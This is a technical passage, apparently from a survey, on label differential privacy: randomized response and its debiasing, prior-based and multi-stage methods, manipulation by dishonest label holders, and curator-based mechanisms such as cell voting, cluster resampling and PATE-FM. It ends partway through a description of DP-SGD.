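Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss $\ell(y)$ measures how badly the model's prediction fits an example if the label is $y$. To derive the correction, it helps to describe randomized response in a slightly different way. With probability $1 - p$ the holder reports the true label, and with probability $p$ the holder draws one of the $K$ labels uniformly at random, which may turn out to be the true one. If

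$$p = \frac{K}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1},$$

the true label comes up with probability $1 - p + p/K = e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1)$, exactly as before. The correction then takes three steps:

1. Averaged over the holder's random draws, the loss on the reported label $\tilde{y}$ is $(1 - p)\,\ell(y) + \frac{p}{K} \sum_{k} \ell(k)$.
2. The sum runs over all $K$ labels, so the learner can compute it without knowing $y$, and subtract it.
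3. Dividing the remainder by $1 - p$ gives back $\ell(y)$.

The debiased loss is therefore

$$\tilde{\ell}(\tilde{y}) = \frac{\ell(\tilde{y}) - \frac{p}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(k)}{1 - p},$$

and it equals the true loss on average, whatever the true label is. Esfandiari and colleagues credit the version for two labels to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and coauthors. They extend it to any number of labels by inverting the matrix of reporting probabilities, which also works when the false labels are not equally likely.

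For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of being ill and is scored with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. The loss is 2.30 if the patient is ill and 0.11 if not. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the debiased loss is 3.58 for a report of "ill" and −1.17 for a report of "healthy". An ill patient reports "ill" 73.1% of the time and "healthy" 26.9% of the time, so the patient's average debiased loss is 2.30, the same as the loss on the true label.

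The two debiased values are further apart than the two true losses, and the gap widens as $\varepsilon$ falls. With two labels, the variance that the randomization adds to one example's loss is

$$\bigl(\ell(1) - \ell(0)\bigr)^2 \cdot \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)^2}.$$

The second factor is 0.92 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so averaging this noise down to the same level takes about 109 times as many examples at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The noise also grows with the number of possible labels. The table shows $1/(1-p)$, the number by which the learner must multiply each loss.

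| $\varepsilon$ | 2 labels | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 96.1 | 952 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 16.4 | 155 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.7 |

A negative loss can also cause problems when training a neural network. If a patient reports "healthy", the debiased log loss has no lower limit, because it keeps falling as the predicted chance of illness approaches zero. A network large enough to memorize the reports can therefore keep lowering its training loss without learning anything useful. Ghazi and colleagues use a debiased gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) to prove their theorem, but in their experiments they train on the noisy labels without it. They instead use mixup, a standard technique that blends random pairs of examples and their labels to make networks less likely to memorize wrong labels.

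Without the correction, a flexible model with enough data will still correctly predict the most likely label, because a label with true probability $q$ makes up $(1 - p)q + p/K$ of the reports, which preserves the order of the labels. An advertiser who bids according to the predicted chance of a sale needs the probability itself, and can recover it after training by subtracting $p/K$ from the prediction and dividing by $1 - p$. In the hospital's case, this turns 31.5% back into 10%. Esfandiari and colleagues also allow a partial correction, which reduces variance but leaves some permanent bias.

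### Sending more than one label

With a hundred possible diagnoses and $\varepsilon = 1$, a patient who uses randomized response reports their true diagnosis only 2.7% of the time. A patient could instead give a noisy yes or no for every diagnosis, as Warner suggested for income classes.

Zhao and colleagues analyse a mechanism similar to RAPPOR, which Google built to collect statistics from users. The label holder sends $K$ bits, one per class. The correct bit is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, and the holder sends each bit correctly with probability $e^{\varepsilon/2}/(e^{\varepsilon/2} + 1)$, which is 62.2% at $\varepsilon = 1$. Changing the label from $y$ to $y'$ changes the correct value of only two bits. Each can change the probability of the message by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so the message satisfies $\varepsilon$-local label DP for any number of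 classes.

Chua and colleagues use unequal probabilities. Each holder sends a random subset $S$ of the labels, which contains the true label with probability $1/2$ and each other label, independently, with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$. To check the guarantee, compare a holder whose label is $y$ with one whose label is $y'$. Every third label has the same chance of being in $S$ in both cases, so only $y$ and $y'$ matter:

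| Which of the two labels $S$ contains | Probability if the true label is $y$ | Probability if the true label is $y'$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $1$ |
| Neither | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $1$ |
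| Only $y$ | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ |
| Only $y'$ | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $e^{-\varepsilon}$ |

No ratio exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the mechanism satisfies $\varepsilon$-local label DP.

The learner debiases a subset by giving every label $k$ the weight

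$$\frac{2(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} \left( \mathbf{1}[k \in S] - \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} \right)$$

and adding up the weighted gradients. (The bracketed indicator is 1 if $k$ is in $S$ and 0 if not.) At $\varepsilon = 1$, a label in the subset gets a weight of 3.16 and a label outside it gets −1.16. The true label is in the subset half the time, so its average weight is 1. Any other label is in it 26.9% of the time, so its average weight is 0.

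How much these designs help depends on the number of labels. Suppose 10,000 patients report at $\varepsilon = 1$, and the learner estimates how many have a rare diagnosis by counting the reports that contain it and correcting the count. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimate.

| | Randomized response | One bit per class | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance per report | $\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+K-2}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}$ | $\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{(e^{\varepsilon/2}-1)^2}$ | $\frac{4e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}$ |
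| 2 labels | 96 | 198 | 192 |
| 10 labels | 191 | 198 | 192 |
| 100 labels | 584 | 198 | 192 |

With two labels, randomized response is clearly better, and with ten, all three mechanisms perform about equally well. With a hundred, sending bits or a random subset is about three times as accurate as randomized response. Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues each prove that their own mechanism is close to optimal for the learning problems they study. The random subset does better than the bits at larger $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 5$ with a hundred labels, a holder who sends bits marks about 7.5 wrong labels on average, while a random subset contains about 0.7.

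### Randomizing among the likeliest labels

An example's features often rule out most labels. If a patient has a cough, there is little point in including a broken ankle among the possible false diagnoses. Ghazi and colleagues' RRWithPrior uses a prior, a set of probabilities for the example's label given what the learner already knows. The holder runs randomized response among only the $k$ most likely labels. If the true label is not one of them, the holder reports one of the $k$ at random.

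A small $k$ makes a truthful report more likely when the true label is on the list, but also makes it more likely that the label is missing from the list. RRWithPrior picks the $k$ with the highest overall chance of a truthful report,

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1} \cdot (p_1 + \dots + p_k),$$

where $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ are the prior probabilities in descending order. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses, and the prior for one coughing patient is 50% for a cold, 30% for flu, 12% for bronchitis, 5% for pneumonia and 3% for tuberculosis. At $\varepsilon = 1$:

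| $k$ | Chance that the true label is on the list | Chance of reporting it if so | $w_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 73.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 92% | 57.6% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 97% | 47.5% | 46.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

The patient therefore randomizes between a cold and flu, and the report is true with probability 58.5%, compared with 40.5% for plain randomized response. Ghazi and colleagues prove that if the prior is right, no other $\varepsilon$-private randomizer has a higher probability of reporting the true label. Privacy holds even if the prior is wrong, because the list of $k$ labels is fixed without looking at the true label.

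A high share of truthful reports does not guarantee that the learner gains information. If the prior for a cold were 80%, the rule would choose $k = 1$, and the patient would report a cold whatever the diagnosis. The report would probably be true, but the learner would gain no information from it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, this happens whenever the prior for one label exceeds 73.1%, so if the prior is that high for the wrong label, patients' reports cannot correct it. Information is also lost in the example above, where patients with tuberculosis and patients with pneumonia both report a cold or flu with equal probability, so no debiasing can distinguish the two groups.

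### Training in stages

If nobody has a prior, the learner can build one from the reports as they come in. Ghazi and colleagues call this multi-stage training. With 10,000 patients, the five diagnoses above and $\varepsilon = 1$, two stages would work like this:

1. The learner splits the patients into two halves without using their labels.
2. The first 5,000 patients run plain randomized response. About 2,020 of their reports are true.
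3. The learner trains a model on these reports and the patients' features.
4. For each remaining patient, the learner uses the model's predicted probabilities as the prior, and sends the patient the resulting list of $k$ labels.
5. Each of these patients randomizes among the labels on the list and reports one. If all the priors were like the coughing patient's, and accurate, about 2,920 of the reports would be true.
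6. The learner trains the final model on all 10,000 reports.

About 49% of the reports are then true, instead of 40%. The gain can be much larger. Ghazi and colleagues ran two stages on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2$, with 65% of the images in the first. In the second stage, the lists had 1.86 labels on average, and the true label was among the first model's top two guesses about 90% of the time. At this $\varepsilon$, randomized response reports the true label 45% of the time when it uses all ten labels, and 79% of the time when it uses a list of two that contains the true label 90% of the time.

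Patients can do all this on their own phones, because each label is used only once. Suppose we change the diagnosis of one patient in the second half. Nothing before this patient's report depends on the diagnosis, including the list that the learner sends. The change alters the probability of any given report by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Everything afterwards depends on the diagnosis only through that report, so the bound covers the complete transcript. The bound holds for every list, so even a dishonest learner cannot weaken it through its choice of list, provided that the phone answers only once. However, half the patients have to wait for the first model, so the protocol no longer works in a single round.

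In another experiment, Ghazi and colleagues rely on a curator to compute the prior from the true labels. They group the CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters of similar pictures, and the curator counts the labels in each cluster and adds noise to the counts at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The noisy counts serve as the prior for every image in the cluster. Clusters average 500 images, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 57. Without a curator, the learner would have to estimate the counts from randomized response at the same $\varepsilon$, and the error would have a standard deviation of about 1,300, more than twice the average cluster size.

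BlockRR, a refinement from 2026, has the same dependence on a curator. Liu and Ding (2026), in *BlockRR*, object that RRWithPrior can erase rare classes altogether. In their test on a version of CIFAR-10 with four rare classes, the model trained with RRWithPrior at $\varepsilon = 1$ did not recognize a single image from any of the four. BlockRR divides the labels into common and rare ones and favours the common ones without ruling out the rest. With three common labels, two rare ones and $\varepsilon = 1$, the setting that favours common labels most gives these chances of a truthful report:

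| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain randomized response | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| BlockRR | 45.2% | 29.2% |
| RRWithPrior with $k = 3$ | 57.6% | 0% |

Rare classes still fare worse under BlockRR than under plain randomized response, so BlockRR is a compromise between the other two methods, both of which are special cases of it. To find out which labels are common, Liu and Ding set aside 1% of the training set and add noise to the counts of its true labels. In the test with four rare classes, that was 335 images, about 10 to 15 from each rare class and 45 to 50 from each common one. A curator's noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ has a standard deviation of about 3, small enough to tell rare classes from common ones, but the standard deviation would be about 35 if the 335 label holders ran randomized response instead.

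### Randomizing first and using the prior later

Multi-stage training must choose a prior before a holder reports, so a better prior that arrives later cannot improve that report. ALIBI, the method of Malek and colleagues, avoids this by collecting the report before choosing the prior. The holder writes the label as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the true label and 0 everywhere else, and adds independent Laplace noise to every entry. Replacing one label with another changes two entries by 1 each, so noise with scale $\lambda = 2/\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon$-label DP.

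At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 2.8, so a single vector tells the learner little. The learner combines it with the current model's prediction using Bayes' rule. If the model gives label $c$ the probability $\pi_c$ and the noisy vector is $o$, then

$$\Pr[y = c \mid o] \propto \pi_c \cdot \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{k} \bigl| o_k - \mathbf{1}[k = c] \bigr| \Bigr).$$

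The learner trains on these probabilities instead of a single label. As the model improves, the learner recalculates them from the same vector. This is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

For example, with three labels and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noisy vector might be $(1.5, -0.4, 0.8)$. At the start of training, the model gives the labels equal probability, and Bayes' rule yields 46%, 17% and 37%. After learning from other examples, the model might give them 20%, 10% and 70%. The same vector then yields 25%, 5% and 71%, so the third label is now more likely than the first.

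Each holder sends one vector without waiting, so ALIBI suits the local model well. But it can reinforce the classifier's mistakes, because a confident but wrong prediction will outweigh the noisy vector. One report can change the odds between two labels by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ it can't overturn a prediction of 90% against 10%. Malek and colleagues argue that Laplace noise keeps more information than randomized response, and report better accuracy than multi-stage training at small $\varepsilon$. The Bayesian step would also work with plain randomized response, where a report of "flu" at $\varepsilon = 1$ would multiply the odds of flu against any other label by 2.7.

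### Numerical labels

If the label is a number, such as an income, the holder can add Laplace noise to it. Zhao and colleagues consider labels between $-T$ and $T$, for which a scale of $2T/\varepsilon$ is enough, because two labels differ by at most $2T$. For incomes between 0 and 200,000 dollars at $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 283,000 dollars. That is too much for one report to be of much use on its own, but averaging 10,000 reports typically reduces the error from the noise to about 2,800 dollars. The noise has mean zero and adds the same constant to the expected squared error of every prediction, so a learner that minimizes squared error doesn't need to debias the labels.

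Some labels, such as income, have no natural upper limit, so the holder has to clip them to a fixed range before adding noise. Clipping incomes at 100,000 dollars instead of 200,000 halves the noise but treats everyone who earns more than 100,000 as earning exactly that amount. More data reduces the effect of the noise but not this bias, so Zhao and colleagues let the range grow with the size of the dataset.

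Liu and Huang (2026), in *RPWithPrior*, carry the idea of a restricted list over to numbers. Earlier methods sorted the numbers into bins and ran randomized response on the bins. RPWithPrior instead keeps the numbers continuous and chooses an interval $[A_1, A_2]$ that contains most of the labels. If the true label $y$ lies in it, the holder reports a random number whose probability density is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as high within a distance $\zeta$ of $y$ as in the rest of the interval (which extends by $\zeta$ at each end). If $y$ lies outside, the holder can report a uniformly random number from the extended interval. The chance that a label in the interval produces a report within $\zeta$ of it is

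$$\frac{2\zeta}{2\zeta + e^{-\varepsilon}(A_2 - A_1)}.$$

For incomes between 20,000 and 100,000 dollars, with $\zeta = 5{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability that the report falls within $\zeta$ of the true income is 25%, compared with 11% for a report chosen independently of the income.

Unlike with Laplace noise, no report can be absurdly large, but the reports are biased towards the middle. In the same example, a person who earns 90,000 dollars reports about 65,000 on average. Liu and Huang train on the reports as they are, which can still give a lower error than unbiased noise at small $\varepsilon$, where variance is a bigger problem than bias.

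Unlike BlockRR, RPWithPrior can run without a curator even when nobody has a prior. Each holder first sends their label with Laplace noise added, and the learner uses a histogram of these reports to choose the interval. Each holder then reports the same label again using that interval. Because both reports use the same label, the total privacy loss is $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

### Why leaving out labels at random does not help

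When a curator trains on a secret random sample of the data, the privacy guarantee can become much stronger, because an observer doesn't know whether a given person's label was in the sample. With a 1% sample, $\varepsilon = 1$ can shrink to about 0.02. This gain does not necessarily carry over to a local version in which each patient's phone stays silent 99% of the time and otherwise runs randomized response.

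This doesn't reduce $\varepsilon$, because the learner can see who stayed silent. The phone has three possible messages: 0, 1 and "missing". Let $r$ be the probability that it reports. Then:

| Message | Probability if the label is 1 | Probability if the label is 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r \cdot \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $r \cdot \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ |
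| 0 | $r \cdot \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $r \cdot \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ | $e^{-\varepsilon}$ |
| Missing | $1 - r$ | $1 - r$ | $1$ |

The $r$ cancels in the first two rows, so the 1% of patients who report reveal as much as they would have without the sampling. Silent patients reveal nothing, but the definition of local label DP has to hold for every message, so $\varepsilon$ is still 1 even though the learner has lost 99% of its data.

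The phone could hide its silence by sending a fair coin flip whenever it would have sent nothing. With $r = 1/2$, this lowers $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.47. But the phone could get the same result by running randomized response directly at $\varepsilon = 0.47$.

### Dishonest label holders

A label holder who doesn't follow the protocol can do more damage in the local model than under a curator, because debiasing magnifies false reports along with true ones.

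In a count of ill patients based on yes/no reports, a "yes" adds $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$ to the estimate after the correction, and a "no" subtracts $1/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$. An honest healthy patient adds zero on average. A healthy patient who skips the randomization and always says "yes" adds $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$, which is 1.6 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 10.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The same lie told to a curator would change the count by 1.

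Collecting more data doesn't solve this. With 10,000 patients at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 liars shift the count by about 1,050, about the same as the standard deviation of the privacy noise. With a million patients and the same 1% of liars, the shift is about 105,000, while the standard deviation of the noise is only 10,000.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that no cleverer protocol can avoid the problem. Their attacker controls $m$ of the $n$ users and can make them send any messages, and the learner doesn't know which users these are. In any non-interactive local protocol that estimates the share of users with some yes/no property, the attacker can shift the estimate by about $m/(\varepsilon n)$. If the same users followed the protocol but lied about their data, they could shift it by only $m/n$. The attack is stronger because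 privacy requires each message to be almost independent of the user's data. Large changes in the data therefore change the messages only slightly, so the learner has to treat small changes in the messages as signs of large changes in the data.

The damage grows with the number of possible labels. When the learner estimates how common each of $d$ values is, the attacker can cause a total error of about $\sqrt{d}\,m/(\varepsilon n)$, up to a logarithmic factor. An attacker who controls a fraction of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ of the users can make the estimates useless. For a hundred labels at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is around 5% of users. This figure is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out constants.

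Cheu and colleagues also find that protocols with the same accuracy among honest users can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation. The mechanisms for labels differ in this way too. With a hundred labels at $\varepsilon = 1$, one false report under plain randomized response adds 58.6 to the debiased count of the label it names. A false subset adds 3.2 to the count of each label it contains, and a false bit adds 2.5. A liar could put all hundred labels in the subset, but this would be easy to spot because an honest subset contains about 27.

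Label DP gives an attacker another advantage because the learner fits the labels to public features. A hundred liars spread over a million patients have little effect, but if they all claim to be 80-year-old women from the same small town, they may determine what the model predicts for that group. In multi-stage training, if liars in the first stage distort the prior enough to push a diagnosis off the list, honest patients in the second stage can no longer report it. When the label holder is an organisation, one dishonest party may control thousands of labels. For example, an advertiser that wants its advertisements to look effective could make up as many purchases as it likes.

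If manipulation is a concern, Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that users' devices run the randomizer, for example through software attestation, in which a device proves to the server which program it is running. A dishonest user can still lie about the label, but the lie then has only the effect it would have under a curator.

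## What a trusted curator can do with the true labels

A curator that holds the true diagnoses can compute the exact total and add noise once, using only enough to hide any one patient's effect on the result. The sensitivity of a result is the largest change that one label can cause in it. A count of ill patients has sensitivity 1, so Laplace noise with scale $1/\varepsilon$ was enough for the hospital's published total.

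To train a model, the curator needs more than a single count: it needs aggregates that carry enough information to predict labels but change little when one label changes. Researchers have used label counts in small regions of the feature space, label frequencies in clusters of similar examples, the votes of many separately trained models, and sums of gradients.

### Voting in cells

Zhao and colleagues divide the feature space into cells of equal size and predict the same label for everyone in a cell. In the hospital's data, one cell might contain all women aged 60 to 64. Without privacy, the curator would predict the most common label in each cell. With privacy, it draws the prediction at random and favours labels with high counts. If $n_{lj}$ people in cell $l$ have label $j$, the curator chooses label $j$ with probability

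$$\Pr[c_l = j] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon n_{lj}/2}}{\sum_{k} e^{\varepsilon n_{lk}/2}}.$$

This is a case of the exponential mechanism, a general way to choose privately among options that have scores. Suppose a cell contains 60 ill patients and 40 healthy ones, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The weights are $e^{3}$ and $e^{2}$, so the curator predicts "ill" with probability $e/(e + 1)$, or about 73%. If the patients had randomized their own diagnoses at the same $\varepsilon$ and a learner had taken the majority of their reports, it would have predicted "ill" only about 54% of the time. The difference grows with the size of the cell:

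| Ill and healthy patients in the cell | Curator predicts "ill" | Majority of randomized reports is "ill" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 73% | 54% |
| 600 and 400 | 99.995% | 62% |

The exponent is divided by 2 because changing one diagnosis changes two counts. If a diagnosis changes from healthy to ill, the weight for "ill" grows by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ and the weight for "healthy" shrinks by the same factor. The numerator and denominator of a prediction's probability can each change it by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so together they change it by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The curator can publish predictions for every cell with a total privacy loss of $\varepsilon$, because each diagnosis counts in only one cell.

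The number of possible labels matters much less with a trusted curator than under randomized response. For the curator to pick the more common of two labels with 95% probability at $\varepsilon = 1$, that label needs a lead of 6 patients. With a hundred labels, a lead of 16 over every other label is enough.

Public features simplify the privacy argument because changing a label affects only one cell. Changing a whole record can move it from one cell to another, which affects two. To protect whole records, Zhao and colleagues replace $\varepsilon/2$ in the exponent with $\varepsilon/4$, which lowers the 73% in the example to 62%. This is more cautious than necessary if the curator fixes the cell boundaries without looking at the data. A record that leaves a cell lowers one count by 1, which changes the probabilities there by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, and the same bound holds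 for the cell it joins. The two factors multiply to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the original exponent already protects whole records.

Public features help more when the labels are numbers. The curator clips the labels to between $-T$ and $T$, averages them in each cell and adds Laplace noise. In a cell of $n_l$ people, one label can move the average by at most $2T/n_l$, so the noise needs a scale of only $2T/(n_l \varepsilon)$. For incomes between 0 and 200,000 dollars, a cell of 100 people and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 2,800 dollars, compared with 28,000 if each person had added noise to their own income. When the features are private, $n_l$ is also sensitive, and one person could move the average of a nearly empty cell a long way. Zhao and colleagues then divide the sum of the labels by $n_l$ or a fixed minimum $n_0$, whichever is larger,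 and use noise with scale $6T/(n_0 \varepsilon)$. With a minimum of 50, the cell of 100 people gets six times as much noise as it does when the features are public.

Cells work badly when there are many features. Ten features with five ranges each make almost ten million cells, so nearly all of the cells would be empty for a hospital with 10,000 patients. In an empty cell every weight is 1, so the curator picks a label uniformly at random. Wider cells contain more patients but mix patients whose risks differ.

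### Resampling labels within clusters

Instead of a fixed grid, Esfandiari and colleagues group the examples into clusters with similar features. This uses no labels, so it costs no privacy. The curator then releases the whole dataset with noisy labels, as in randomized response, but draws the false labels from those that are common in the same cluster. (The paper also has a peer-to-peer version without a curator.) For each cluster $c$ with $n_c$ examples, the curator:

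1. Computes the frequency of every label.
2. Adds Laplace noise with scale $\sigma/n_c$ to each frequency.
3. Raises any result below a floor $\tau$ to $\tau$, and lowers any result above 1 to 1.
4. Adjusts the results so that they sum to 1 and none falls below $\tau$. Call the adjusted frequencies $\tilde{q}$.
5. Keeps each example's true label with probability $1 - \lambda$, and otherwise replaces it with a label drawn from $\tilde{q}$.

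The floor protects people with rare labels. If the curator set the frequency of a rare illness to zero, the released file would list that illness only for patients who have it. With the floor, the file lists the illness with probability at least $1 - \lambda + \lambda\tau$ for a patient who has it and at least $\lambda\tau$ for a patient who doesn't. The ratio of the first probability to the second is at most $1 + (1-\lambda)/(\lambda\tau)$.

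Esfandiari and colleagues state the privacy guarantee as

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sigma} + \ln\left(1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda\tau}\right),$$

where the first term pays for the noisy frequencies and the second for the resampled labels. The first term is too small by a factor of two. The proof gives each frequency a sensitivity of $1/n_c$, which is right for one frequency. But when a healthy patient becomes ill, the frequency of "ill" rises by $1/n_c$ and the frequency of "healthy" falls by $1/n_c$. Each frequency has its own noise, so each can make an outcome $e^{1/\sigma}$ times as likely, and the first term should be $2/\sigma$.

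Even with the clipping and adjustment, the published bound can still be too low. For a cluster of 100 patients, half of them ill, with $\sigma = 1$, $\tau = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the published formula gives $\varepsilon = 2.25$. Changing one patient from healthy to ill makes it 19.7 times as likely that the adjusted frequencies are exactly 60% ill and 40% healthy and the file lists this patient as ill. A factor of 19.7 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 2.98$, which is above the published bound but within the corrected one of 3.25.

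The correction matters for anyone who copies the recommended settings, $\sigma = 1/\varepsilon$ and values of $\lambda$ and $\tau$ that make the second term equal to $\varepsilon$. These settings give a guarantee of $3\varepsilon$. Esfandiari and colleagues claim only that the guarantee is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is still true.

#### Heterogeneity and the error that remains

In a cluster of 1,000 patients, 10% of whom are ill, the corrected formula gives a total $\varepsilon$ of about 1 when $\sigma = 4$, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.969$. The noise in each frequency has a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points, so the file closely preserves the cluster's average risk. But the mechanism keeps only 3.1% of the individual diagnoses and redraws the rest.

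Resampling does little harm if everyone in the cluster has the same risk. But suppose half the patients are in their seventies with a risk of 5%, and the other half are older with a risk of 15%. After resampling, about 9.8% of the younger half and 10.2% of the older half are labeled ill. A model trained on the file will predict roughly 10% for both, and a larger cluster with the same mix would not help.

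Esfandiari and colleagues measure this problem with the cluster heterogeneity $\phi$. For each example, they add up the absolute differences between each label's probability given the example's features and its probability in the example's cluster, then average these sums over all examples. In this cluster the sum is $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$ for every patient.

The learner can undo some or all of the mixing with a corrected loss, which the curator releases together with the file. Esfandiari and colleagues define it through a matrix inverse, which simplifies to

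$$\tilde{\ell}(\tilde{y}) = \frac{\ell(\tilde{y}) - \beta \sum_{k} \tilde{q}(k)\,\ell(k)}{1 - \beta}.$$

This is the debiased loss for randomized response, except that the cluster's frequencies replace the uniform distribution and the curator can choose how much to correct. Setting $\beta = \lambda$ removes the bias completely, so in the example the two halves would again have risks of 5% and 15% on average. But this correction also divides by $1 - \lambda$, which multiplies each loss by 32. Plain randomized response at $\varepsilon = 1$ multiplies it by only 2.2, so a hospital that wanted a full correction would do better without the clusters.

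The mechanism is therefore most useful with little or no correction. With $\beta = 0$, the bound that Esfandiari and colleagues prove on the model's excess risk contains a term proportional to

$$\lambda K \left(\phi + \frac{K\sigma}{s} + K\tau\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of labels and $s$ is the size of the smallest cluster. More examples do not remove this error unless they also allow better clusters. Its three parts come from differences within clusters, noise in the frequencies, and the floor. In the example they are 0.1, 0.008 and 0.1, so the noise hardly matters.

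Smaller clusters usually have lower heterogeneity but noisier frequencies. A curator with more data can reduce heterogeneity while keeping clusters large. When there are many labels, clusters need to be large. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that when clusters are much smaller than the number of labels, no mechanism with a fixed $\varepsilon$ can reliably determine which labels occur in which cluster, even if the clusters have no heterogeneity.

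### Letting models vote

A curator can also train many models on the true labels, keep the models secret, and release only their noisy votes. Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta (2018) analysed such a scheme for label privacy in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability*. The curator splits the data into disjoint parts, trains a model on each part, and has the models vote on the labels of public examples. Anyone can then train a new model on those examples and the winning labels. If nearly all the models agree, changing one model's vote can't change the winner, so releasing the winner uses almost none of the privacy budget. The algorithm uses up its budget only on examples where the vote is close, and stops after a fixed number of them.

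PATE, which stands for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, is a framework of the same kind for deep learning. It calls the secret models teachers and the released model the student. PATE requires a set of public examples without labels, which can be hard to find when the features are private. Malek and colleagues observed that under label DP the curator already has one: the training set with its labels removed. Their version, PATE-FM, works like this:

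1. The curator divides the $n$ labelled examples at random into $T$ equal parts.
2. It trains one teacher on each part. Every teacher sees the features of the whole dataset but only the $n/T$ labels in its own part.
3. The curator picks a random example and counts the teachers' votes for each label.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the counts. If the highest noisy count is below a threshold, it skips the example.
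5. Otherwise it adds fresh noise with a smaller standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to the original counts, and gives the student the label with the highest result.
6. Once the student has enough labels, it trains on them together with all the unlabelled examples.

Because the parts are disjoint, changing one label affects only one teacher. That teacher may become a completely different model, but it still has only one vote per example. Its vote could change on every example, so the privacy loss grows with the number of examples the teachers label for the student.

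In one of Malek and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 800 teachers had about 62 labels each. The curator answered 250 questions with $\sigma_2 = 300$. One changed vote moves two counts by 1, so over 250 questions the counts can move by a total distance of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. The standard formula for Gaussian noise gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.36$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for these votes. Using a sharper analysis, Malek and colleagues report 0.29 for the whole procedure.

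The teachers and the student have so few labels that they depend on learning from unlabelled images. They are trained with FixMatch, which makes a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image and uses the partly trained model to classify it. If the model gives one class a high enough probability, FixMatch treats that class as the label and trains the model to predict it for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. With 800 teachers, only 60.8% of the noisy votes were right, but the student reached an accuracy of 86.9%.

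Using more teachers allows more noise for the same chance of picking the right winner, but leaves each teacher with fewer labels to learn from. This tradeoff is much harder with 100 classes than with ten. To reach about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of images in 100 classes, Malek and colleagues used only 20 teachers and answered 9,400 questions with $\sigma_2 = 2$. This gave an $\varepsilon$ of 715, which provides essentially no privacy guarantee.

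If the threshold is too low, the curator answers questions on which the teachers disagree, and these answers are often wrong and cause more privacy loss. If it is above about 75% of the teachers, the student learns only from the easiest images. Training the teachers also takes a lot of computing power. Malek and colleagues estimate that PATE-FM used 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computing as ALIBI, their method based on Laplace noise. FixMatch needs distortions that leave the label unchanged. These are easy to find for a photograph of a dog, but it is much less clear how to distort a patient's age or an advertisement's price without changing the outcome.

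### Adding noise to gradients

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one, and moves the model's weights according to the average. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight. DP-SGD, the standard private version, perturbs the sum of the gradients:

1. Draw a random batch of about $n_1$ examples.
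2. Compute each example's gradient from its features and true label.
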